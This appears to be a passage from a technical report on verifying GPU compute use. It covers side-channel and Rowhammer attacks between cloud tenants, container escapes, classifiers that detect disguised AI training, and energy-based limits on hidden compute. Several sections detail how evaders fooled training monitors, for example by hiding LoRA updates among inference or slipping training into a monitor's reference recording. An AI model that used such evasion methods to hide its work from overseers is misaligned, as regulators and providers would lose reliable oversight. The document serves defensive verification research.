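MIG gives each instance its own section of the L2 cache. Gu and colleagues confirmed on an H100 that ordinary reads and writes in one instance never push data out of another's section. But each kernel launch slightly changes the timing of some memory reads in the other instances, so a tenant can tell when its neighbour launches kernels, even without administrator rights or access to the GPU's performance counters.

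Each language model has its own pattern of kernel launches. A classifier used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 candidate models the neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94%. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 100% is perfect. The attacker had recordings of all 20 models in advance, and no third tenant was using the GPU. A model outside the list or a busier GPU would make the task harder.

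The launches also revealed the length of the model's answers. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, the attacker determined the exact length of answers between 30 and 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. Prompt lengths leaked too, though hardly at all for a model that processes its prompt very quickly. Together the two lengths hint at the task, since a summary, for example, has a long input and a short output. All this assumes the model answers one request at a time. When it handles several together, the attacker sees a set of answer lengths but can't match them to prompts.

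An H200 gave the same results. On the older A100 and A30, kernel launches had no such effect and the side channel failed, although two cooperating programs could still communicate.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA gave them no details of any fix for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but said Blackwell chips isolate instances better and so weaken the signal. AMD, whose MI300X has a similar feature that the team could not test, planned to advise customers to follow existing best practice. Tenants can protect themselves by renting a second instance to generate noise, or by merging their kernels into fewer, longer ones, which takes a lot of engineering.

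An earlier leak came through the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache where the GPU keeps recent translations of virtual memory addresses into physical ones. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that NVIDIA had not divided the last level of this cache on Ampere chips, the A100's generation, so all MIG instances on a GPU share it. They used it to build a covert channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rents out MIG instances. The channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy, and more than 25 kilobits per second while the victim was training neural networks.

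In a preliminary side-channel test, the same team identified without error which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was using. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket but had sent no update by the time the team published. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA says Hopper chips no longer have this leak.

At 31 kilobits per second, a program could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 8 milliseconds. A model with 7 billion parameters in a 16-bit format is much larger:

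7 × 10⁹ × 16 bits ÷ 31,000 bits per second ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 42 days.

The covert channel that Gu and colleagues built on the H100 reached only 1.57 kilobits per second, so leaking the same model through it would take more than two years. These channels therefore put keys and passwords at much greater risk than whole models.

MIG also does not divide the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues used that connection to build a covert channel between MIG instances. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker learns little from the connection if a neighbour's model fits in GPU memory, because inference then hardly uses it. Training uses it far more. Miao and colleagues also found that programs sharing a GPU through MPS could observe each other's use of its video and image circuits. NVIDIA acknowledged receiving their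 findings in February 2024.

### Leaks between virtual machines

Virtual GPUs that take turns on a chip compute one at a time, but traces of one tenant's work can remain after its turn ends. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang used such traces to mount an attack on an A10, the chip that clouds most often use for virtual GPUs. The attacker controlled only its own virtual machine, but the attack required the provider to have placed that machine on the victim's GPU.

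The attack identified, with up to 91% accuracy, the web pages a neighbour viewed on a virtual desktop. In another test, it revealed a Counter-Strike 2 player's hidden opponents. Both victims were running graphics software, so the results don't show how much an AI workload would leak. NVIDIA decided the problem was not a bug and lifted its embargo in March 2025. It told the team newer chips would isolate the TLB better.

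Tenants with separate GPUs may still share the links between those GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez et al., 2025) tested one such link, NVLink, on two older chips, the P100 and the V100. When users shared a machine but worked on different GPUs, an attacker could tell 18 applications apart with an F1 score of nearly 98%. The attack also worked between two virtual machines with separate GPUs, where the attacker identified which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6%.

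The team created both of those virtual machines inside a single machine rented from Google, so the test shows that linked V100s leak, but not that Google would ever assign them to different customers. The team did not test later versions of NVLink or the switches that connect larger groups of GPUs.

The leak between virtual machines came from counters that record NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's driver can block ordinary users from reading them, but a tenant with a whole GPU chooses its own driver. Slowing the counters to one reading per second, DCGM's default rate, helped only partly. The F1 score for the characters stayed above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. A provider that relies on these counters to measure usage therefore has to control who else can read them.

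### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Accessing some rows rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change the bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. It lets a program alter data it has no permission to access.

Rowhammer attacks change bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show one on a GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The GPUHammer website describes how one user of a time-shared card changed a single bit in another user's image-recognition model, cutting its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The provider's record of GPU time would still have been correct, but the victim would have paid for useless results and might have failed a check that re-ran its work.

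According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, NVIDIA's answer in July 2025 was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair any single changed bit in a small block and detect two. ECC slowed machine-learning work on the A6000 by up to 10%.

Three more attacks followed in April 2026, and all of them could reach beyond the GPU to the server itself. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, required the server's IOMMU, which limits the parts of memory each device may access, to be off. It is off by default in the server's start-up settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The third, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU on because it combined changed bits with flaws in NVIDIA's driver, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system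 takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

ECC still stopped all of these. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced so many changed bits that ECC could no longer cope:

| Attack | Changed bits per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Protections on during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No ECC | Altered another user's data |
| GeForge | 18 | Neither ECC nor IOMMU | Control of the server |
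| GPUBreach | 45 | IOMMU | Control of the server |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Neither ECC nor IOMMU | Access to all of the server's main memory |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | ECC and, by assumption, IOMMU | Control of the server |

With ECC on, GPUThor also caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud.

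Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor on four models of card but could turn on ECC only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack defeated ECC on all four. The researchers had rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option, so its customers could not have followed NVIDIA's advice to use ECC.

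No complete patch exists. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, warns that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory hardware. According to OSG's summary of guidance issued in August 2026, NVIDIA recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and reviewing how tenants share GPUs. NVIDIA also says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the route from the GPU to the server. GPUBreach is a reason for caution here, since it got past an active IOMMU through the driver.

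Customers and vendors seem to judge the danger differently. EGI SVG (2026), the vulnerability group of a European research-computing network, advises sites with GDDR6 cards not to share GPUs between tenants. heise online's *GPUBreach* notes that Google paid the GPUBreach team $600, while serious flaws in Chrome sometimes earn $43,000.

All the cards in these experiments use GDDR6 memory. The A100, H100 and other chips that dominate large-scale training use high-bandwidth memory instead, so the results provide little evidence about them. The A10 uses GDDR6 and may therefore be vulnerable, but OSG notes that NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

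### Escapes through software

A tenant who breaks out of a container can reach everything on the machine. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over the host. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8. A similar flaw from 2024 needed a second patch in early 2025 because researchers found a way around the first. Unlike Rowhammer, these problems disappear once the provider updates its software.

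The tools that collect usage data also have security flaws. On 28 July 2026, NVIDIA patched vulnerabilities in DCGM-Exporter and in its BlueField and ConnectX networking products, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). An intruder who controlled the exporter could change the usage figures after the GPU had measured them correctly.

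SemiAnalysis' *most neoclouds suck at security* counts reported vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's driver, its CUDA software, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, and finds no clear increase so far, although some observers expected AI models to uncover a great many such flaws. SemiAnalysis cautions that it is early, and that some defensive work can't yet be made public.

Physical attacks have repeatedly broken TEEs, and manufacturers generally place such attacks outside what they promise to prevent.

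### What an attack does to the usage record

If a tenant on one MIG instance discovers which language model its neighbour runs, this breaches the neighbour's confidentiality but does not make the provider's figures for GPU-hours, activity and power any less accurate. The provider can still bill both tenants and estimate their compute.

Two tenants could in principle use a covert channel to hide their cooperation from the provider's network records, but the known channels are far too slow for training one model across two rentals. Machines that train a model together exchange data about its parameters at almost every step, and one full exchange for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, would take the 42 days calculated above.

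Control of the host is much more serious for accounting. Suppose an intruder makes a tenant's tensor activity read 5% when it is really 40%. A provider that uses this reading in the FLOP formula will report an eighth of the true compute. The intruder could also falsify the figures for every other tenant on the machine. When the provider discovers the intrusion, it has to discard all readings taken since the intrusion began, and it may not know when that was.

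Forging the readings does not alter records kept elsewhere. The billing system still has the GPU-hours, and a power meter outside the server would show that the chips were doing more work than the forged readings indicate. These records are not enough to recover the exact figure, but they can reveal a large understatement.

Altered firmware is harder to find than an altered driver because it runs at a lower level and can feed false counts to unmodified software. Attestation should reveal it if the keys that sign its reports are safe. Someone who steals one GPU's key can forge reports for that GPU, and theft of the manufacturer's key would put every report in doubt.

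An escape matters most when the tenant is on a MIG instance or in a container, because it removes the provider's main advantage, control of the host. A tenant with a whole GPU can forge readings without any attack, and so can an operator that runs the host. For a regulator checking such an operator, stolen signing keys and physical attacks are bigger threats than escapes.

### Arrangements for tenants who distrust each other

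| Arrangement | What researchers got across the boundary | Suitability for tenants who distrust each other |
|---|---|---|
| Separate servers | Nothing in these experiments | The safest choice, if the provider checks the firmware between tenants |
| Whole GPUs in one server | Patterns of NVLink traffic, on V100s | Good, if no NVLink connection joins different customers' GPUs |
| MIG instances | The neighbour's model and answer lengths, on the H100 | Acceptable if neighbours may learn what kind of work is running |
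| Virtual GPUs taking turns | Web pages viewed, on the A10 | Poor for sensitive work |
| MPS | Use of the video and image circuits, on desktop and server GPUs | Unsuitable |
| Time-slicing without partitions | Changes to another user's data, on the A6000 | Unsuitable |

Separate servers protect tenants from each other best, but they usually give the provider the weakest readings of compute use. MIG gives much better readings but allows some leakage between tenants. A provider that wants both strong isolation and good readings could rent out whole servers, keep control of the operating system and confine each tenant to containers, although a tenant might still break out of its container and falsify its own record.

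## Classification experiments: telling training from other work

A bill can show that a tenant had enough GPU-hours for a large training run, but not that the tenant trained anything. In 2026, several researchers tried to detect training without looking at the tenant's code or data. They used the GPU's own readings, the current in its power cable, and simulated power data for a whole facility. In tests on real hardware, none with more than eight GPUs at once, their methods detected ordinary training well but were less reliable against some attempts to disguise it.

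### What training looks like from outside

Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training takes three times as much energy per token as inference because it includes a backward pass. They consider this a physical limit on disguising training, because a tenant can spread out the energy use but can't train the model without it. However, the comparison assumes equal numbers of tokens, and a monitor outside the software doesn't measure how many tokens the GPU processed. A busy inference service can use as much energy as a slow training run.

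The pattern over time is more distinctive. Memory speed is the main limit on the parameter update at the end of each training step, so the GPU's arithmetic units are less busy and its power draw dips. Gargiulo and Kulp found this update to be the most recognisable part of training. When many GPUs train one model, their power draw rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle of about one second. Text generation has a less regular rhythm because serving software keeps adding requests to the batch and removing finished ones.

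Training also uses more memory. Besides the parameters, the GPU must store how much each one contributed to the error, and the most common training methods keep two running averages per parameter. Memory use tends to climb at the start of a run and then level off. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier measures how much memory use changes over the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to stop rising.

A single snapshot of activity isn't enough to tell training from other work. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in training and in 286 other configurations, 101 of which fell within the training range. Reading a long prompt looks especially similar to training because both process many tokens at once.

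### Accuracy with and without detailed counters

For their main experiment, Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and recorded the nine built-in readings once a second. The jobs included training models with up to 70 billion parameters, inference on larger models, cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and video rendering. They divided the recordings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each one. A random forest, a classifier in which hundreds of decision trees vote, labelled each window as training or something else.

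The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These results include disguised jobs, which made up almost half of the training runs, but the classifier had usually learned from other runs with the same disguise. On undisguised work, it was at least 99.4% accurate even when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of its training data. A provider could therefore add a new GPU model without rebuilding the classifier, as long as the classifier had learned from a wide enough range of chips. Classifiers trained on data from a single consumer card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs.

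Gargiulo and Kulp got a similar result from one external measurement. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and took ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would have been 55% accurate.

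Accuracy was still about 95% with only one sample in 256, so a slower and cheaper probe might be enough. The inference recordings contain only prompt reading, which makes the test harder in one respect because prompt reading resembles training, but they leave out the token-by-token generation that a real service also performs.

More detailed readings are available, but with much higher overhead. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's profiling tool to read performance counters for each kernel and check the size of a model during inference. A customer could use this to tell whether a provider is serving a smaller model than promised. The code for the experiments, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests false size claims on an H100 and two consumer GPUs. Because Wave checks model size, its accuracy is not comparable with that of a training detector.

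Rahman and Tajdari put the runtime overhead of Wave's profiling at 1,200–5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. No provider could run it continuously. Spot checks might be practical, since Wave's minimum-size test needs only two generated tokens, but confidential mode disables the performance counters that the method requires.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier themselves. Over five rounds, they invented disguises, tested them against the current classifier, and retrained it on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise, including varying the load, using less memory, imitating other software, and mixing training with inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed many of these and failed completely against one. After retraining, it recognised every disguise it had already seen.

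An adversary might invent a disguise that isn't in the training data, so the researchers also tested each family on a classifier trained on the others. Average accuracy was 92.2%. The worst results came from the last round, in which the evader could study the inner workings of the previous classifier. Accuracy was 87% for one family in that round and 43% for the second. The second used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and hid these small updates among a lot of inference.

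LoRA mixed with inference was also the hardest to detect of the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested in another 680 recordings. A classifier trained on the other three detected it 48–88% of the time, compared with at least 99% for each of the others. The parameter update took up only about 1% of each recording, too little to change statistics calculated over the full five seconds. When they added a rule to detect the brief dip in current, the rate rose to at least 98%. They had tuned the rule to cause no false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but it caused some when they tuned it on one part of those recordings and tested it on the rest.

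Disguises also slow training down. For four models, Gargiulo and Kulp report training speeds 28–69% lower than with ordinary full fine-tuning. With a 69% drop, a tenant would need more than three times as many GPU-hours for the same amount of training, all of which would appear on the bill.

The poor results for LoRA matter more for rules about fine-tuning than for rules about frontier training. LoRA changes so few parameters that it is better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a large one from scratch. Rahman and Tajdari detected disguised training spread over several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time, even when the classifier's training data did not include that disguise.

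A power meter outside the computer can also reveal that a workload is disguised. In 49 tests on a desktop machine, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with a reading from the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts under several of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. The provider's own meter would pick up this extra power, which GPU readings leave out.

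### Learning forbidden work or permitted work

A classifier that learns from labelled examples can recognise training on many kinds of machine, but only if its examples resemble what tenants run. Kimpson instead used a current probe on an H200 to test a monitor that learned only the permitted work (generating text, processing prompts and idling). The monitor flagged anything that looked different, without having been given any examples of training.

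The monitor scores how unusual each five-second window is. The threshold is the score that 95% of the windows in a second recording of permitted work stay below. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

Kimpson hid training in five ways, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows for each. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

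That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms while it was generating text, but with so little data, Kimpson's upper estimate of the rate during generation is still about six an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

A conventional classifier trained on the same GPU did nearly as well. Classifiers trained on other recordings were much less reliable. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own data. The one trained on disguised examples labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but missed one hidden training run entirely. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which result each would give.

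An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the GPU is doing something outside the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work. Such a monitor is reasonable for a tenant that has agreed to serve one model and do nothing else. Research teams change their code often and would keep setting off alarms, so a provider would need a classifier that recognises training itself.

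### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's monitor depends on two recordings of permitted work. It learns from one and uses the other to set its threshold. He calls a failure loud if it causes alarms during permitted work, which alert the verifier to a problem. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training without any such warning.

| Error in the recordings | Hidden training | Permitted work | Type of failure |
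|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time missing from both | Flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle time missing from the first, present in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training secretly included in the second | One run missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |

In the second case, the monitor had never learned to recognize idle GPUs, so it gave idle windows very high scores. Those scores raised the threshold, and hidden training then fell below it.

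Secret training in the second recording works in a similar way. The threshold is set so that 5% of that recording's windows score above it. If training makes up about 5% of the windows, its high scores fill that top 5% and raise the threshold to their level. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 of permitted work, just over 5% of the total, the monitor stopped detecting the hidden run that most resembled inference.

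A verifier can check the monitor by running some training as a test. This would have exposed the mistake with idle time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of plain training. It would not have exposed the 18 added windows, because with those in the recording the monitor still flagged more than 99% of plain training, which looks less like inference than the hidden run did. Test runs therefore need to resemble the disguised training that the verifier is worried about.

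Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several sessions. A reference recorded from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Secret training during the recording is mainly a problem for an outside verifier, or for a provider that lets tenants demonstrate their own workloads, because a provider that hosts the model can make the recordings itself.

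### Detecting training from a facility's power supply

An outside verifier may not be able to attach a probe to every GPU, so Kimpson and colleagues look for the cycle of computing and communicating in the power supply of a whole facility. The cycle's frequency drifts because every training step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested network link can delay the rest. In their simulation, a simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs, but only 59% of runs whose frequency wandered by about 0.1 cycles per second.

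They replaced it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a slowly changing frequency. The new method detected at least 96% of training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averaged over a full second, the highs and lows of a one-second cycle would cancel out.

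Of eight ways to hide the cycle, only large variations in the amount of work per training step defeated the detector. They hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small training experiments, these variations also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

All the power data came from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet confirmed the results at a real one. One job accounted for 90% of the simulated AI workload's peak power. A single job would rarely take so large a share at a cloud facility with hundreds of tenants, so a provider would probably do better with a meter on each rack or each tenant's cluster. Other equipment with a similar power cycle can set off the detector, and enough energy storage between the GPUs and the meter could smooth the cycle away.

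### Why most alarms could be false

A provider checking for undeclared training is looking for something rare. Suppose its tenants run 10,000 jobs that they declare as something other than training, and 1% of these are really training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole jobs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
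| Everything else | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |

The classifier finds almost all the hidden training, but only 99 of its 402 alarms, about a quarter, are correct. In the original experiment, more than 97% of the flagged windows were training. The share is lower here because training makes up only 1% of the jobs, compared with 62% of the runs in the experiment.

The published rates apply to 30-second windows, and a 30-day job contains 86,400 of them. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a non-training job of that length would produce about 2,600 flagged windows, so the provider would have to judge the job by its overall pattern. Combining windows would average out random errors, but it would not help with a non-training job that consistently looks like training, because the classifier would make the same mistake throughout.

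The provider can also use its billing records to exclude jobs too small to matter. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs are large enough, and 1% of those are undeclared training, it can expect two correct alarms and six false ones. The proportion of false alarms is the same as before, but a few employees could investigate eight cases properly.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability for each window, and the provider chooses the threshold for an alarm. They expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold that catches nearly everything, and a provider to prefer a higher one that bothers fewer customers. The best threshold also depends on what follows an alarm. Asking a tenant to explain an unusual job is a small burden, and the tenant may have a good answer. Suspending an account or reporting a customer over a single alarm would mostly punish innocent tenants in this example.

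### From test servers to a shared cloud

The classifiers are only as trustworthy as their readings, which a bare-metal tenant could forge. Rahman and Tajdari want the hardware to protect the readings on the chip, sign them so that nobody can replay old ones, and confirm that the monitoring software is unaltered. Monfared and colleagues instead look for signs of GPU use in the timing of computations and memory access, which doesn't depend on the GPU's own counters. A provider can also install its own power meters, but it would need to test a classifier on their signals.

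Shared GPUs raise a different problem, because a power reading covers the whole chip. If one tenant on a MIG-partitioned GPU trains a model with permission while its neighbour serves another, a classifier based on power may detect training without identifying which tenant is responsible. Activity readings for each instance could help, but none of these studies tested MIG. The closest evidence is three of Kimpson's runs in which training and permitted inference took turns on one GPU. The monitor flagged every training window, though the lowest score was only slightly above the threshold.

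The experiments were also much smaller than a frontier training run. Kimpson used one model with 168 million parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari never used more than one server. They expect training across many servers to remain recognisable because it requires so much communication, but they have not tested this. The jobs they tested left out large-scale data processing and inference for many users at once, both of which are common in real data centres and could cause false alarms. They also did not test chips from other manufacturers or evaders who write their own GPU kernels.

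Rahman and Tajdari say their nine readings protect privacy because they contain no code, model parameters or training data. A fast current probe is more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical side channels to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and in some cases to reconstruct users' text. A provider could reduce this risk by sampling more slowly.

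## Measuring the amount of work from power and timing

Compute accounting requires the number of operations a chip performed. A provider can use a classifier to detect that a tenant is training a model, and Kimpson's current probe can flag work that doesn't match a declaration, but neither measures that number. The FLOP formula gives only a rough estimate unless someone measures utilisation. Power looks like a promising substitute because every operation uses energy and the verifier can own the meter.

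Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work such a meter could miss. For NVIDIA's A100, even a verifier who knows which number format the declared work used cannot rule out hidden work larger than the chip's entire capacity in that format.

### Why one reading fits many amounts of work

A chip's power draw at any moment is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

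Overhead is the power that the chip draws whether or not it computes, for example through leakage current and cooling. The energy per operation varies a great deal, so a verifier cannot get the operation rate by subtracting the overhead from the total power and dividing by a constant. It varies because a digital circuit uses energy mainly when its bits flip between 0 and 1. Longer number formats have more bits to flip, and some data flip more of them than others. Fetching data from distant memory involves more circuits. The energy of each flip also rises with the square of the supply voltage.

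Clock speed does not directly affect the energy per operation, because doubling it doubles both the power and the number of operations per second. But chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, and a higher voltage raises the energy per operation.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects by multiplying matrices on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. Number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and data values changed it by a factor of almost 1.9. Memory use changed it by only 4%, though it would probably matter more for work that spends most of its time moving data. The team couldn't set the clock speed on the cluster, so they could not measure the effect of voltage and assumed a factor of about 1.5.

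The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, so the amount of work done with the same energy could differ by a factor of about 25.

Power readings also reflect any work the software does to recompute results. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a training run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the chip because of recomputation.

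### Two limits on hidden work

Suppose an operator declares some work, and the verifier has a trustworthy meter. Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier has already confirmed by other means that the declared work ran in the declared format. The verifier still has to find out whether the chip did anything else.

The energy recorded over the period is the sum of three parts: the declared work, any hidden work, and the overhead. A high total is suspicious only if it exceeds the most that honest work could have used. The verifier therefore has to allow for declared work at its highest plausible energy per operation and for the highest plausible overhead. If both were really at their lowest, the difference is energy that the verifier can't account for. Dividing it by the least energy that a hidden operation could need gives the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the reading:

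hidden operations ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) × declared operations + ΔE₀] ÷ r_cov.

Dividing both sides by the chip's capacity turns this into a share, which Kimpson and colleagues call β_en:

β_en(h) = h × (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_cov + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_cov × C_max).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| C_max | Operations the chip could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion per second, at 16 bits |
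| h | Declared operations as a share of C_max | Depends on the declaration |
| r_hi, r_lo | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_cov | Lowest energy for each added hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| ΔE₀ | Difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy | 41.2 watts × length of the period |
| γ | Peak rate of the hidden work's format divided by that of the declared format | 2, for 8-bit hidden work |

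To measure r_cov, the team ran a separate experiment in which they added different amounts of extra work to otherwise identical ten-second runs and measured how fast total energy rose with the added work. Dividing a job's total energy by its number of operations would have included overhead that the chip draws anyway, and so overstated the energy used by each additional operation. To measure the overhead, they recorded the A100's power in several idle states, from a cold start to just after heavy use, and got readings between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. They then widened that range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error.

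Hidden work also takes time. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, leaving at most 1 − h, and the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. The capacity limit is therefore

γ × (1 − h).

Hidden work needs both energy that the verifier can't account for and time on the chip, so the tighter of these two limits caps how much can be done.

### An hour on an A100

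At 312 trillion operations per second, an A100 could perform 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. If the operator declares 20% of that, or 2.25 × 10¹⁷ operations, the declared work may have used between 247 and 492 kilojoules, a range of 245 kilojoules. The uncertain overhead adds 148 kilojoules (41.2 watts × 3,600 seconds).

The verifier therefore can't account for 393 kilojoules. At 0.51 picojoules each, that would pay for 7.7 × 10¹⁷ hidden operations, more than three times the declared work and 0.69 of the chip's capacity. The chip has enough free time for 1.6 times its capacity, so energy sets the limit here. The same calculation for other declarations gives:

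| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Limit that governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work makes the energy total harder to interpret but leaves less time for undeclared work. The worst case for the verifier is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The value can exceed 1 because the table measures capacity in 16-bit operations, while the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast.

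The verifier's uncertainty is greatest at a utilisation close to the 40% typical of well-tuned training. An honest operator with an efficient training run would therefore leave the verifier with about as much uncertainty as the formula allows.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use the least possible energy at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. It also assumes that hidden work runs at NVIDIA's advertised peak speed. At the speeds the team's own programs reached, the worst case falls to 0.91.

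To find out how much of this room undeclared work can actually use, the team compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used similar amounts of energy, but one also included undeclared operations. The largest undeclared load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of capacity, at a point where the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for a verifier with a meter and a known format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

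### What would narrow the range

Extra information can lower the bound to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity. The conditions in each row of this table also apply to the rows below it.

| Added condition | What it changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | Energy per declared operation is between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work under known operating conditions | Uncertainty in that energy falls from 1.09 to about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
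| Hidden operations need at least as much energy as those in a tested model layer | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | Uncertainty in the overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work lets the verifier measure its energy directly instead of allowing for a wide range. The remaining 0.05 picojoules is the assumed difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%, which would justify a smaller figure for identical chips. They did not test different models or cooling systems. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, the worst case would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

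This step also requires knowing the operator's clock speed, which determines the voltage. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1, hardly better than before. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed message, the facility could lock it, or an antenna near the rack might pick it up from the circuits' radio emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, a verifier can't use any of these methods today.

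The next biggest improvement comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful computation. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros. To get a more realistic value, the team ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text in an 8-bit format. The layer needed about five times as much energy per operation. That is good evidence about this layer, which they tested in two configurations. But it doesn't establish a minimum for all useful computation, so a verifier who relied on it would be guessing what an adversary wants to run.

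Alternatively, the verifier could assume that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues consider highly likely for a frontier model. This assumption lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66 if the verifier has only the meter and the declared format, and from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work.

In the last row, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead, which no declaration can establish. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would halve the bound again, to 0.030.

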